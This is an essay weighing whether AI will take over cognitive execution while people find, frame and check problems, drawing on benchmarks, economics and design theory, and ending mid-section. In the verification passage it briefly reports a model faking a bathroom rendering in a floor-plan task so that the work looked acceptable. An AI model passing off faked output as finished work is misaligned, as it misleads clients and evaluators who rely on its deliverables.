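# If AI automates cognitive work, will people become problem solvers? The arguments for and against

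## The prediction and what it assumes

Many economists, executives and researchers expect AI to change what people do at work more than whether they work. They predict that AI will do most cognitive work, including analysis, coding and writing, while people will mainly find, frame and judge problems and assess the results. Versions of this prediction go back to at least 2017, and in 2026 the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, repeatedly put forward his own in interviews.

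Suppose a hospital has long waiting times. Problem finding is noticing that patients with hip pain wait seven months for a first appointment, and that the hospital could do something about it. Problem framing is turning "the waits are too long" into a problem with a goal, limits and a test of success, such as giving nine in ten patients an appointment within eight weeks without adding surgeons or delaying cancer patients. Execution is cognitive work whose goal and terms someone has already set, such as rebuilding the clinic timetable, rewriting the letters and changing the booking software. Verification, the last step, is establishing that the new timetable is correct and does what the hospital wanted. The prediction is that AI will do the execution and people will do the rest.

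### Four versions of the prediction

The consulting firm Deloitte gave an early and unusually full statement of this prediction in *Reconstructing work* (2017). Humans would define problems, machines would help find solutions, and humans would check that the solutions were acceptable. The argument is historical. Artisans organised work around a product, whereas factories organised it around tasks, the narrow specialised steps of Adam Smith's division of labour. Deloitte argues that this change made automation possible, because a firm can only mechanise a step that it has first isolated and defined. It follows that machines will eventually absorb any job that consists only of defined steps, so Deloitte proposes building jobs around problems instead.

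Deloitte distinguishes between creating knowledge and using it. Everyone wants a happy retirement, for example, but few people can say what theirs would be. Before an automated investment adviser can help, the client has to work out what would make them happy, what they can expect to afford and how far they would change their spending. This produces the income streams, goals and appetite for risk that the software works on. Deloitte also describes a British eldercare scheme in which specialists treating the same patient, who had each worked through a separate list of duties, began meeting every week to discuss that patient's quality of life. Outcomes improved significantly over the first nine months. The improvement came from reorganising people, and the AI tools that Deloitte imagines assisting such a team were only a proposal.

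Deloitte did not think any of this would happen by itself. Henry Ford's early plants had staff turnover of nearly 380 percent, and capital and labour had to negotiate what a good factory job looked like. Deloitte calls for a similar negotiation over AI, so its essay is as much a recommendation as a forecast.

The World Economic Forum's *Forget problem-solving. In the age of AI, it's problem-finding that counts*, an opinion article from September 2023, is narrower and more confident. Its author argues that workplaces have rewarded people who found unobvious solutions to obvious problems since the Industrial Revolution, but that AI is now so good at solutions that the scarce skill becomes spotting where to apply it. For example, salmon farmers use cameras and AI to feed fish according to how hungry they are, which wastes less feed and improves growth, but someone first had to see that machine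 perception could be useful on a fish farm. The author expects this kind of discovery to need people from many backgrounds, liberal arts graduates as much as engineers, and expects AI to create significantly more jobs than it removes, potentially at higher wages.

The scientist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a much stranger argument. He does not think people have a special mental ability that AI lacks. He writes that a little randomness easily produces originality, and that machine learning systems already reproduce human judgement in many domains. But he argues that a computational system has no reason of its own to pursue one direction over another, so an AI has to get its goals from outside. People get theirs from a long biological and cultural history.

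Wolfram also argues that people will never run out of choices to make. Many systems are what he calls computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run every step. Societies are like this too, so however much people automate, something will eventually happen that the automation does not cover. There are then endlessly many directions to explore, no computer can explore them all, and no theory can be used to work out which is right. In the hospital, AI might shorten whichever queue the managers chose, but someone has to decide what matters before anyone can calculate whether hip patients should wait longer so that children can be seen sooner. Wolfram does allow that AIs may one day form a civilisation with a history of its own, but he doubts that people would recognise what it did as pursuing goals. His argument establishes a role for human choice,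 but it gives much less indication of how many people would earn a living by choosing. He does expect new occupations to keep appearing, as they did after telephone switchboards and bookkeeping were automated, often after a gap and with different skills.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the version of this prediction that most workers are likely to have heard. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, he tells people worried about their jobs that a job's purpose and the tasks and tools that go into it are "related, not the same". He wants his own software engineers to solve problems and does not care how many lines of code they write. He treats coding as their task and says their purpose, which includes diagnosing problems, evaluating results and "looking for new problems to solve", will not go away. He therefore expects Nvidia to employ more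 engineers, and he makes the same case for radiologists, whose numbers grew while software became able to read scans.

Huang has repeated the point often. In an interview reported by Ma (2026) in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, he added "identifying new needs" to the engineer's purpose. At an event for startup founders that July, he argued that companies have so many ideas waiting that cheaper programming will lead them to hire more programmers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*). Nvidia profits from the AI boom, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* raises the possibility that he is "just talking his book". This financial interest is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it does not make the argument wrong.

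Huang himself makes an exception to the distinction. He told Fridman that disruption is very likely "if your job is the task". So the reassurance covers only people whose jobs contain something beyond the tasks AI can do, and the distinction doesn't show how many people that is. A purpose can also remain after the people who served it are no longer needed. The hospital will still want shorter waits in 2035, but it may not need its current staff to achieve them.

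### Tasks, jobs, complements and substitutes

Economists who study automation make a related distinction between a task, which is one unit of work, and a job, which is a bundle of tasks that one person does. The hospital's booking clerk telephones patients, fills cancelled slots, chases missing referral letters and warns the surgeon when a clinic is about to overrun. Software that fills cancelled slots automates one of these tasks and leaves the clerk with the rest. The hospital might then give the clerk new tasks, or merge what is left of two clerks' jobs into one.

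Which of these happens depends partly on how the software changes the value of the clerk's remaining skills. AI complements a skill if better AI makes the skill more valuable, and substitutes for it if better AI makes it less valuable. One system can do both to the same person's skills. If timetables become almost free to produce, skill at drawing them up is worth less, while skill at spotting which clinic needs a new one may be worth more. The prediction requires AI to substitute for execution and complement the rest, including what the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call opportunity judgment, the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve something.

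People also use "complement" more loosely, which can make the case look stronger than it is. Deloitte calls human and machine intelligence complements, and its classic example is a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, held eight years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Players could enter with any mix of humans and machines. Two amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at directing their machines. The result shows that a human-machine team could beat other combinations at the time. But a team that outperforms a machine one year can lose that advantage within a decade, so the result doesn't show that the human's contribution grew more valuable as chess programs improved, which the economic definition requires.

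### Two meanings of "abstraction"

People who make this prediction often say that we will work at a higher level of abstraction. "Abstraction" has two meanings here, and work can become more abstract in one sense without becoming more abstract in the other.

In software, an abstraction is a layer that hides detail. The booking clerk clicks on a free slot without seeing the database commands that reserve it, and the programmer who wrote the booking system used a language that hides the processor's instructions. An AI agent that turns a request in ordinary English into a working program adds another layer. Huang is describing this in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview when he says that coding now simply means giving a specification. He says the number of people who can do it has gone from 30 million to probably a billion, and that every carpenter will be a coder.

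In thinking, abstraction means extracting a general structure from particular cases. A manager who compares the queues for scans, beds and operating theatres may realise that each queue moves only as fast as a single scarce resource allows, so extra staff anywhere else would change nothing. Wolfram uses "automation" for technology that packages many steps into the push of a button, and "abstraction" for science that packages many details into an idea people can discuss as a whole, though he regards both as the same kind of progress.

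People can use a tool to work on a higher layer without knowing much about the cases beneath it, but they need some acquaintance with those cases to see a structure they share. The clerk who can now order a new timetable in one sentence is working on a higher layer than before but may understand the hospital's queues no better. Huang's billion coders would therefore be able to instruct software, but they would not necessarily know what is worth asking it to do.

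### Four meanings of "problem solver"

"Problem solver" is looser still. Someone who says that people will become problem solvers may mean any of four things.

The prediction may mean that people will find problems. The World Economic Forum article makes this claim, and gives the example of a hospital nurse who notices, without being asked to look, that a fifth of patients arrive before their test results, so their appointments are wasted.

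They may mean that people will frame problems, which is the main idea in Deloitte's version. Framing involves choices that look technical but aren't. If the hospital aims to reduce the average wait, it can succeed by treating many easy cases quickly while the hardest cases wait longer than ever. A target for the longest waits would push it to treat the hard cases sooner.

They may mean that people will solve the problems AI cannot. Suppose the AI's otherwise excellent timetable fails because two surgeons refuse to share an operating theatre, and someone has to persuade them. This is real work, but it consists of whatever AI leaves over, so it changes with each new model. Deloitte attributes a similar view to the pessimists, who see people filling the few gaps that AI leaves in the economy. The prediction, properly stated, is the stronger claim that particular kinds of work will stay with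 people and become the main part of what they do.

Or they may mean that people will check answers. If a hospital's waiting list shrinks by a third, someone has to find out whether the hospital treated the patients who left the list or they gave up and went elsewhere. Deloitte reserves this job for humans, and Huang lists "evaluating the result" among the things engineers will keep doing.

These activities overlap. Huang told Fridman that he deliberately under-specifies his instructions so that Nvidia's 43,000 employees can improve on what he imagined. He partly frames the problem, and his staff finish framing it as they carry out the work. Someone who gives an AI agent a loose brief likewise leaves part of the framing to the AI, along with the execution.

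### How much execution AI can already do

All four versions assume that AI can carry out well-specified work. The most direct measure of this for office and creative work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Most of its 240 projects are samples of past work bought from freelancers. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200; the mean was 28.9 hours and about $630.

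Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare the two and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work and consider it at least as good as the professional's. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it passes.

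In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the top score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, which is roughly sixteen times Manus's score thirteen months earlier. The same table gives 21.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

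Better models explain only part of the progress. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised the work until the first had fixed it. Progress is also uneven. In those tests, projects that took people longer were no harder for the AI, but it still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The automation rate also measures only quality, not price. The center capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project, below the $200 median for a human, but a client would also have to pay for failed attempts.

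Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects from the index if they required talking to the client or working in a team, and they checked that every brief contained enough information to finish the job. In one project, the AI has to make a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. Somebody has already found and framed the problem by deciding that the ring should change, and how. The index therefore comes close to measuring execution alone, and even a score of 100% would not show that AI could find and frame problems.

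People also still had to verify the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on two new models, it gave them automation rates two to three times as high as human evaluators did. In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and catching the fake required opening the file and looking at the 3D model itself. The human evaluators in the original study needed only 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, but they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which a client commissioning new work doesn't have.

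### The argument as six premises

The versions differ in emphasis, and none of their authors sets out every step. Put together, the argument needs six premises:

1. Execution becomes cheap. AI can carry out most well-specified cognitive work at a small fraction of what it costs to pay a person.

2. Framing stays with people. Deciding what is worth solving, and what would count as solving it, does not pass to AI as execution did.

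3. Cheap execution makes framing more valuable. When a new timetable costs almost nothing, knowing which timetable to ask for is worth more than it was.

4. People can check AI's work and learn the judgment required. This has to hold even for people who no longer do the execution themselves.

5. There is enough such work at decent pay. The hospital, and the economy around it, needs finders, framers and checkers in numbers comparable to the people who used to carry out the work.

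6. Workers get a share of the gains and a say in what is done.

Different authors rely on different premises. Wolfram argues mainly for premise 2. Huang argues for premise 5 by pointing to a backlog of ideas, and the World Economic Forum article asserts premises 3 and 5 together. Only Deloitte discusses premise 6 at length, in its call for a new negotiation over what a good job is.

Premise 2 matters most, because premise 1 can be true without it. Mazeika and colleagues illustrate this with the pocket calculator. It replaced clerks who did sums, but they could retrain for work that no calculator could do. An AI with general cognitive skills might be able to do the new work too. If it can also frame problems, the prediction fails however cheap execution becomes. If premise 5 fails, the prediction comes true for only a minority, and the rest need some other source of income. The prediction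 could come true without premise 6. The booking clerk might spend her days framing problems and checking answers, as predicted, but someone else would pick the problems and she would earn the same wage as before.

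## Whether framing problems can stay a human task

Premise 2, that framing stays with people, could fail if framing and solving are too intertwined for people to hand over solving and keep framing. It could also fail if the two can be separated but AI learns to do both.

### Problem finding in an art studio

The best-known evidence that finding problems is a separate skill comes from a Chicago art school in the 1960s. The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi brought 31 students, all men in their third or fourth year, into a studio one at a time. Each student chose from 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a gearshift, an antique book and a velvet hat, then arranged his choices and drew a still life while an observer took notes and photographs. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, about half the students chose quickly and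 seemed to know what they would draw before they began, while the others picked things up, turned them over, rearranged them, erased and started again.

The researchers scored what each student did before drawing: how many objects he handled, how unusual his choices were compared with other students', and how closely he explored the objects. A student who only carried an object from one table to the other got the lowest mark for exploration, while one who peered through the prism or folded the hat into new shapes got a higher one. They scored the drawing stage similarly. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had made them.

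Students who explored more before drawing produced more original work. Their combined score for that stage had a correlation of 0.54 with originality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with craftsmanship was 0.28, which was not statistically significant in so small a group. The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. According to Sawyer, the problem finders had been far more successful as artists, and eight of the 11 students who had shown the least problem finding had left art. Freeman (1994), in *Appendix: The Artists Project*, adds that people who were gregarious and could withstand the pressures of the art world were also more likely to succeed.

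This evidence is modest, since it comes from 31 men at one school and from judges who agreed only loosely. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi themselves warned against concluding that handling more objects makes anyone original. Still, the evidence suggests that people differ in how they look for problems, and that this difference is separate from technical skill.

One of their results, however, casts doubt on premise 2. Of the individual behaviours the researchers scored, the one most closely correlated with originality, at 0.61, was how far students departed from the arrangement in front of them while drawing, by moving objects around on the paper, leaving some out or adding things that weren't there. Part of this correlation may be circular, since critics would presumably consider a drawing with invented objects original. But it suggests that the better problem finders were still finding the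 problem after they had started drawing. If they had given their arrangements to someone else to draw, that person would have done that part of the problem finding.

### Problems that take shape during the work

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973) gave a general account of how this happens. For Simon, a well-structured problem has a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply that test. The solver can also set out in advance the starting point, the goal, the available moves and any knowledge that might be relevant, using a feasible amount of computation. A problem that lacks some of these features is ill-structured. Simon thought that almost all the problems we face in the world are ill-structured, and that even proving theorems and playing chess are less well-structured than they look.

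His main example is an architect designing a house. The client gives a number of rooms and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 to get a realistic figure. At this point nobody has a test for telling a good design from a bad one, and nobody could list every material or shape the architect might consider. The architect starts anyway, breaking "house" down into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. On reaching the heating, the architect remembers that it has to keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside. The architect then has a well-structured problem to work on for an hour or two. That problem changes when the boiler turns out to need a chimney where the client wanted a window.

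Simon thought a machine could work in the same way. One component solves the current problem. Another detects familiar features, retrieves related knowledge from a large memory and uses it to add new constraints, goals and options to the problem. The problem is well-structured at any moment but ill-structured over the whole job. *Expertise of the Architect* (Akin, 1987) supports part of this account, reporting that experienced architects change a problem's parameters, both overall and in detail, according to how well the work is going.

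Organisations do this too. Simon quotes a description of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord set out in general terms the speed, range, guns and armour he wanted. Naval constructors turned this into rough schemes, engineers placed the machinery, ordnance officers placed the guns, and about fourteen departments eventually had a say. Late in the process they generally discovered that their requirements overlapped and they couldn't all have the best of everything, so they met to agree on compromises. The First Sea Lord had framed the problem only roughly, and the people doing the work settled much of what the ship was for.

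An AI agent would face the same problem in the hospital. Suppose the managers tell it to get nine in ten hip patients a first appointment within eight weeks. Partway through, it finds spare clinic time on Friday evenings, after the last bus. It would have to decide whether offering a patient a slot they can't get to counts towards the target, and whether a patient who turns one down goes to the back of the queue. Those decisions could make the target meaningless. If the agent asked the managers about every such point, it would save them little time, but if it decided for itself, it would be doing part of the framing. So the more of a job people delegate, the more framing they delegate with it, unless they design the work so that these choices come back to them.

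Simon concluded that AI would need no new kind of mechanism to handle ill-structured problems. He wrote that earlier programs had mostly lacked a very large memory whose contents could keep changing the problem as work went on. Large language models don't work as he imagined, but they do apply an enormous amount of knowledge to whatever they are given, so that part of his argument has held up well.

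Csikszentmihalyi disagreed with him. Simon and his colleagues had written a program called BACON that rediscovered scientific laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, from data. Csikszentmihalyi objected that the programmers had given BACON data they already knew to contain a regularity, along with the means of describing it. He wrote that a bright high-school student could do as much with the same help, and that nobody would call the student creative. Still, he expected that programs might one day replicate creativity, but only if they could choose among ill-defined concerns and rank problems by importance.

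A deeper difficulty than missing knowledge is that some problems can't be stated fully without some idea of how to solve them. Also in 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that social policy consists largely of "wicked" problems. These have no definitive formulation and no point at which the work is finished, and their solutions can be better or worse but not true or false. In their example of poverty, each account of the cause already points to a remedy. If poverty means low income, a planner has to ask whether the cause lies in the economy or in people's skills, and if it lies in their skills, the schools become part of the problem.

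Simon's architect lacks information, which can come from memory, a handbook or a specialist. Rittel and Webber's planner may have all the information, but people may still disagree about what would be an improvement. In the hospital, even complete knowledge about hips wouldn't settle whether hip patients or children should have priority.

### Choosing a representation

Part of framing a problem is choosing how to represent it. Suppose a chessboard is missing two opposite corners, and you have 31 dominoes that each cover two squares. Can the dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying out placements would take a very long time, but thinking about colour settles the question quickly. The missing corners are the same colour, and every domino has to cover one black square and one white, so the dominoes can't cover the board. More generally, Simon says that a problem may be impractical to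 solve in one representation and easy in another.

The choice also affects what people try to fix. The hospital's analysts could use the same records to describe the long wait as a flow of patients through a series of bottlenecks, and the problem would then likely be a shortage of operating-theatre time. If they instead described it as a list of people whose hips are getting worse, the problem would be working out who can't safely wait.

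Finding a representation like this is abstraction in the thinking sense, which means extracting a structure from particular cases. An AI that is good at abstraction will therefore do some of the framing, even if no one meant to delegate it. This weakens the idea that people can stay ahead of AI by working at a higher level of abstraction. People might still choose between the representations the AI proposes, but that is a smaller job than thinking of them.

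### Whether meaningful work is harder to automate

The software engineer Fernando Borretti (2026), in *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, goes further and argues that no kind of work is safe from automation just because it is meaningful. For 250 years, he writes, machines have taken over tasks for which someone could design a machine or write down a procedure. He defines all such tasks as drudgery, so by his account automation has kept making work better. The tasks that still need a human are a mix of meaningful ones, like writing essays, and tedious ones, like dealing with one's own paperwork. In his view, whether people consider a task good or bad has no bearing on how hard it is to automate, so a technology general enough to do the tedious tasks would do the meaningful ones as well.

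Many software firms now let AI write the code while engineers move "one level up" to direct it. Borretti thinks this arrangement exists only because today's models don't learn on the job, have no long-term memory they can revise, and are poor at organising large bodies of code. Companies are spending trillions of dollars to overcome these weaknesses. If they succeed, he expects software engineering to disappear as a profession.

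Borretti says that drudgery and meaningful work are "in the same complexity class", a computer science term for problems that need comparable computing resources, but he uses it as a metaphor and offers no measurements. His chart of progress shows automation rising sharply to 100% of tasks once artificial general intelligence arrives, though the definition he borrows from OpenAI's charter only requires machines to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Premise 2 is about the remaining work, which might be a small share.

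AI's record so far supports half of Borretti's argument, that being meaningful doesn't protect a job. Whether AI gets good at a task seems to depend heavily on whether someone can test the result, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues see a growing gap between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Testability has little to do with how meaningful the work is. Research mathematics can be deeply absorbing, and software can check a formal proof line by line. Arranging an elderly parent's care across three agencies is mostly drudgery, yet no software can confirm that it has gone well. But if testability matters this much, AI may take over different tasks years apart, with framing problems among the later ones because the results are so hard to test.

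His account of engineers moving up to directing AI deserves the most serious attention. If they direct AI only because it can't yet direct itself, they should have less directing to do as models improve.

### How much framing AI already does

Csikszentmihalyi's complaint about BACON suggests asking who chose the problem and who set the test of success in any demonstration of AI doing research. Often people did both, but in some recent work AI has begun to do a little of each.

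*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, is the best-known test of AI as a source of research ideas. In it, 49 expert researchers and an AI system proposed projects on seven topics in language processing, such as reducing bias and improving factual accuracy. The system used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate thousands of ideas per topic, then removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from the AI, rated its ideas as more novel (about 5.6 out of 10, against 4.8 for the humans' ideas) and perhaps slightly less feasible. People chose the topics and designed the test, but the AI framed problems itself by choosing what to work on within each topic.

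For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested the ideas by having people carry them out. They recruited 43 researchers and assigned them proposals at random, some from people and some from the AI. Each recruit spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which reviewers scored blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

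Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models would do. The gap between the two rounds of scores matters more. As we would expect from Simon's account, experts who read a proposal couldn't reliably tell how good the problem was until someone had spent weeks working on it. People who hope to specialise in picking good problems from a list written by AI may therefore struggle to do so.

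Much more recent evidence comes from *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn's (2026) benchmark of what AI researchers call taste. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but they test only the designing and interpreting. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test describes each experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the AI decides what to try next. It can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same tasks, coding agent and limits, and compared the AI with the best human attempt at each task.

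One measure of taste is how little computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach that score and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 40 divided by 20, or 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took, has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

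Deciding which experiment to run next is a kind of framing, because it turns a vague aim into a question that a test can answer. On Jaffe and Sherburn's eight-problem benchmark, AI has already beaten the best of a small group of experts at this narrow task. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and wrote the scoring rules, and they say the benchmark doesn't cover picking problems worth solving.

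A side experiment on four of the tasks also removed the scoring rule. The models were told that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human experts had kept their scoring rule. In almost every run, the models built their own test of success, which is part of framing by any definition. The older Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data as the test, and these tests often predicted the real score badly. Opus 5.0 took a more sensible approach, often looking for public data that matched its guess about what the hidden test contained.

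Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality, using an AI classifier to sort 540 of the models' submissions by how far they departed from published methods. The classifier found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so the result does not show that invention remains human. The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

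*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) raises doubts about how stable an AI's preferences are. The benchmark tests 14 models on 502 research and engineering questions, each with two options, one better than the other. Swapping the order of the options changes many models' answers, so a model gets credit only if it picks the better option in both orders. A model that always chose the first option would not be showing good judgement, even when that option was the better one.

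AI's most spectacular results are in mathematics, where it also plays the smallest part in choosing the problem. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems of interest to specialists, in areas from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. An unreleased model found the arguments, people worked with the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote versions that a computer could check. In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

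So people supplied the problems, and the rules of proof determined whether the answers were correct. The model must have done plenty of framing within the proofs, because writing a proof involves deciding what to prove first and how to represent it. But neither release shows an AI deciding that a question nobody had asked was worth asking. This appears to be the division of labour that the prediction describes.

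This example is less encouraging as a picture of future work. Many problems that mathematicians care about already exist in papers and lists that took decades to accumulate, and it takes few people to send 4,000 of them to a model with one prompt each. Making progress on 372 of them without the model would have occupied many mathematicians. Humans still framed the problems, but framing took very little of their effort at the time.

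Ordinary software work offers different evidence, because nobody hands the engineers a finished list. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's finding that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is the best sign that people are still involved at a leading laboratory, but it is a poor measure of framing, because "steer or contribute" covers an engineer who decides what to build, one who rewrites a function the AI got wrong and one who points it to the right file. The first is framing and may last. The other two make up for the AI's current weaknesses, which Borretti thinks is true of all such work. The figure doesn't separate the three, or show who chose the goal or the test for the remaining 12%. A series of such figures, split by what the human did, would test his argument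 much better.

### Knowing what people want and deciding what to want

Those who argue that framing problems will stay a human task often confuse knowing what people want with deciding what to want.

Knowing what people want is a matter of evidence, and there is no obvious reason why AI shouldn't become very good at it. An AI with access to the appointment system and the laboratory's records could notice, as the nurse does, that a fifth of patients arrive before their test results. It could then read ten thousand complaints to find out whether patients minded. It could also interview the client who wants a happy retirement but can't say what that would involve. Wolfram argues that an AI has to get its goals from outside. He may be right, but an AI could do that by inferring what people want, without anyone stating a problem, and so could do much of what people call problem finding.

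Deciding what to want is different, because there may be no fact to discover. The hospital's patients disagree about who should wait, and some haven't thought about it. An AI can predict how they would vote, work out what each choice would cost and suggest a compromise. But the hospital has no priority for the AI to identify until someone with the right to decide sets one.

Hill (2026) distinguishes three steps in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, whose title refers to a model that TypeSafe AI designed to make cheap, structured decisions inside other software. Evaluation means assessing something against a criterion. Organisational judgement means working out which considerations matter and what to conclude from them. In authorisation, someone with the right to decide determines whether those considerations are enough to commit the organisation. In the hospital, software can evaluate a thousand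 timetables against the eight-week target. Judgement includes asking whether eight weeks was a sensible target for frail patients. Authorisation is the board agreeing to run the new timetable from Monday. Hill argues that one step can become far cheaper while the others cost as much as before.

How long the deciding stays with people depends largely on whether they do it because AI can't or because people should. If people keep a task only because AI does it badly, they will lose it when AI improves.

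Chess shows how framing problems can stop being a human task. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov championed games in which people and computers played as teams, and others took these teams as a model for work in general. The 2005 freestyle tournament showed that the human's role was to decide which lines the machines should examine and whose advice to follow. Engineers who supervise AI agents now do something similar. But the programs improved, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, after about a day of playing against itself, beat one of the strongest existing chess programs over a hundred games without losing one. It is no longer clear that a human adds anything to such a team.

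Simon had counted chess among the ill-structured problems because playing a whole game means continually redefining the problem, but that didn't protect the humans who directed chess teams. Chess does have a fixed test of success, however, so the teams never had to argue about what they were trying to achieve. They stopped needing the human's skill at pursuing a goal that the rules had already set. Their fate is therefore a good precedent for most of the framing in this section, from choosing representations to designing experiments. It is a much weaker precedent for a hospital whose patients want different things.

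Keeping a person on the team out of habit can make results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people and AI worked together, and reports that simply combining the two often produces worse results than the stronger partner alone. The largest analysis it cites pools 106 experiments, mostly from before today's language models and with very mixed results. The paper concludes that people should move towards specifying and overseeing the work. But specifying also takes skill, and someone who does it badly could worsen a capable AI's results, just as a weak chess player would when paired with a chess engine.

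Reasons of the "should" kind don't depend on skill in the same way. A surgeon usually knows better than the patient what a hip replacement will do, but can't consent to it on the patient's behalf, because it is the patient's body. Similarly, a community might insist on choosing its hospital's priorities, directly or through people it can remove from office, even if an AI would choose more wisely by most people's standards. Wolfram's argument is perhaps strongest when read this way. An AI could produce goals, at random if necessary, but that wouldn't give anyone else a reason to adopt them.

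This is a more durable basis for premise 2 than any current weakness of AI, but it covers much less work. It protects only the right to decide, which a small board can exercise on behalf of thousands of employees and patients. It gives no special protection to the analyst who found the problem or the manager who turned it into a target. It also does not guarantee that a person makes each decision. Hill notes that a policy can authorise actions in advance, so that no person approves them when they happen. If a board lets software move any appointment below a certain risk score, it has made one decision and may never be asked about the thousands of appointments the software then moves.

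## Why cheap execution could make human judgment more valuable

Premise 3 is that framing becomes more valuable when solutions are easier to carry out. Suppose a nurse at the hospital realises that hip patients could have their X-rays on the day of their first appointment. The idea probably isn't worth pursuing if an analyst needs two months to redo the timetable, but it is if AI can do it in an hour. Dozens of smaller ideas that staff never used to mention also become worth pursuing. Noticing possible improvements therefore becomes a more useful skill, provided that AI doesn't notice them first.

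### Prediction and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb gave an early version of this argument in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). They divided decisions into prediction and judgment. Prediction means using the information you have to generate information you don't, such as the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. They regarded recent AI as a technology for making prediction cheap, and asked how this would affect the value of judgment.

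When a bank isn't certain whether a payment is fraudulent, it has to weigh how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs it $100 and refusing an honest customer costs it $10 in lost business. It should then refuse any payment with more than about a 9% chance of being fraudulent. If refusing an honest customer costs $50 instead, the threshold rises to about 33%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 20% chance of being fraudulent if the lost business costs $10, but approve it if the lost business costs $50. The prediction is not much use without a judgment about how bad each mistake would be.

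Similarly, in radiology, software might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant, but someone still has to weigh the risk of an unnecessary biopsy against that of a missed cancer. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether that would be a radiologist, another doctor or a new kind of specialist. Judgment can therefore become more valuable without benefiting the people who now make the predictions.

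They found that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. The bank example suggests another limit. If its predictions were perfect, the bank would never make either mistake, so it would no longer need to know what the mistakes cost.

The 2019 model also assumes that only humans can judge, on the grounds that AI could not work out a person's preferences outside simple experiments in closed environments. That assumption was reasonable at the time, but it is harder to defend now that an AI can interview the person or read thousands of complaints.

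### A model of repeated improvement

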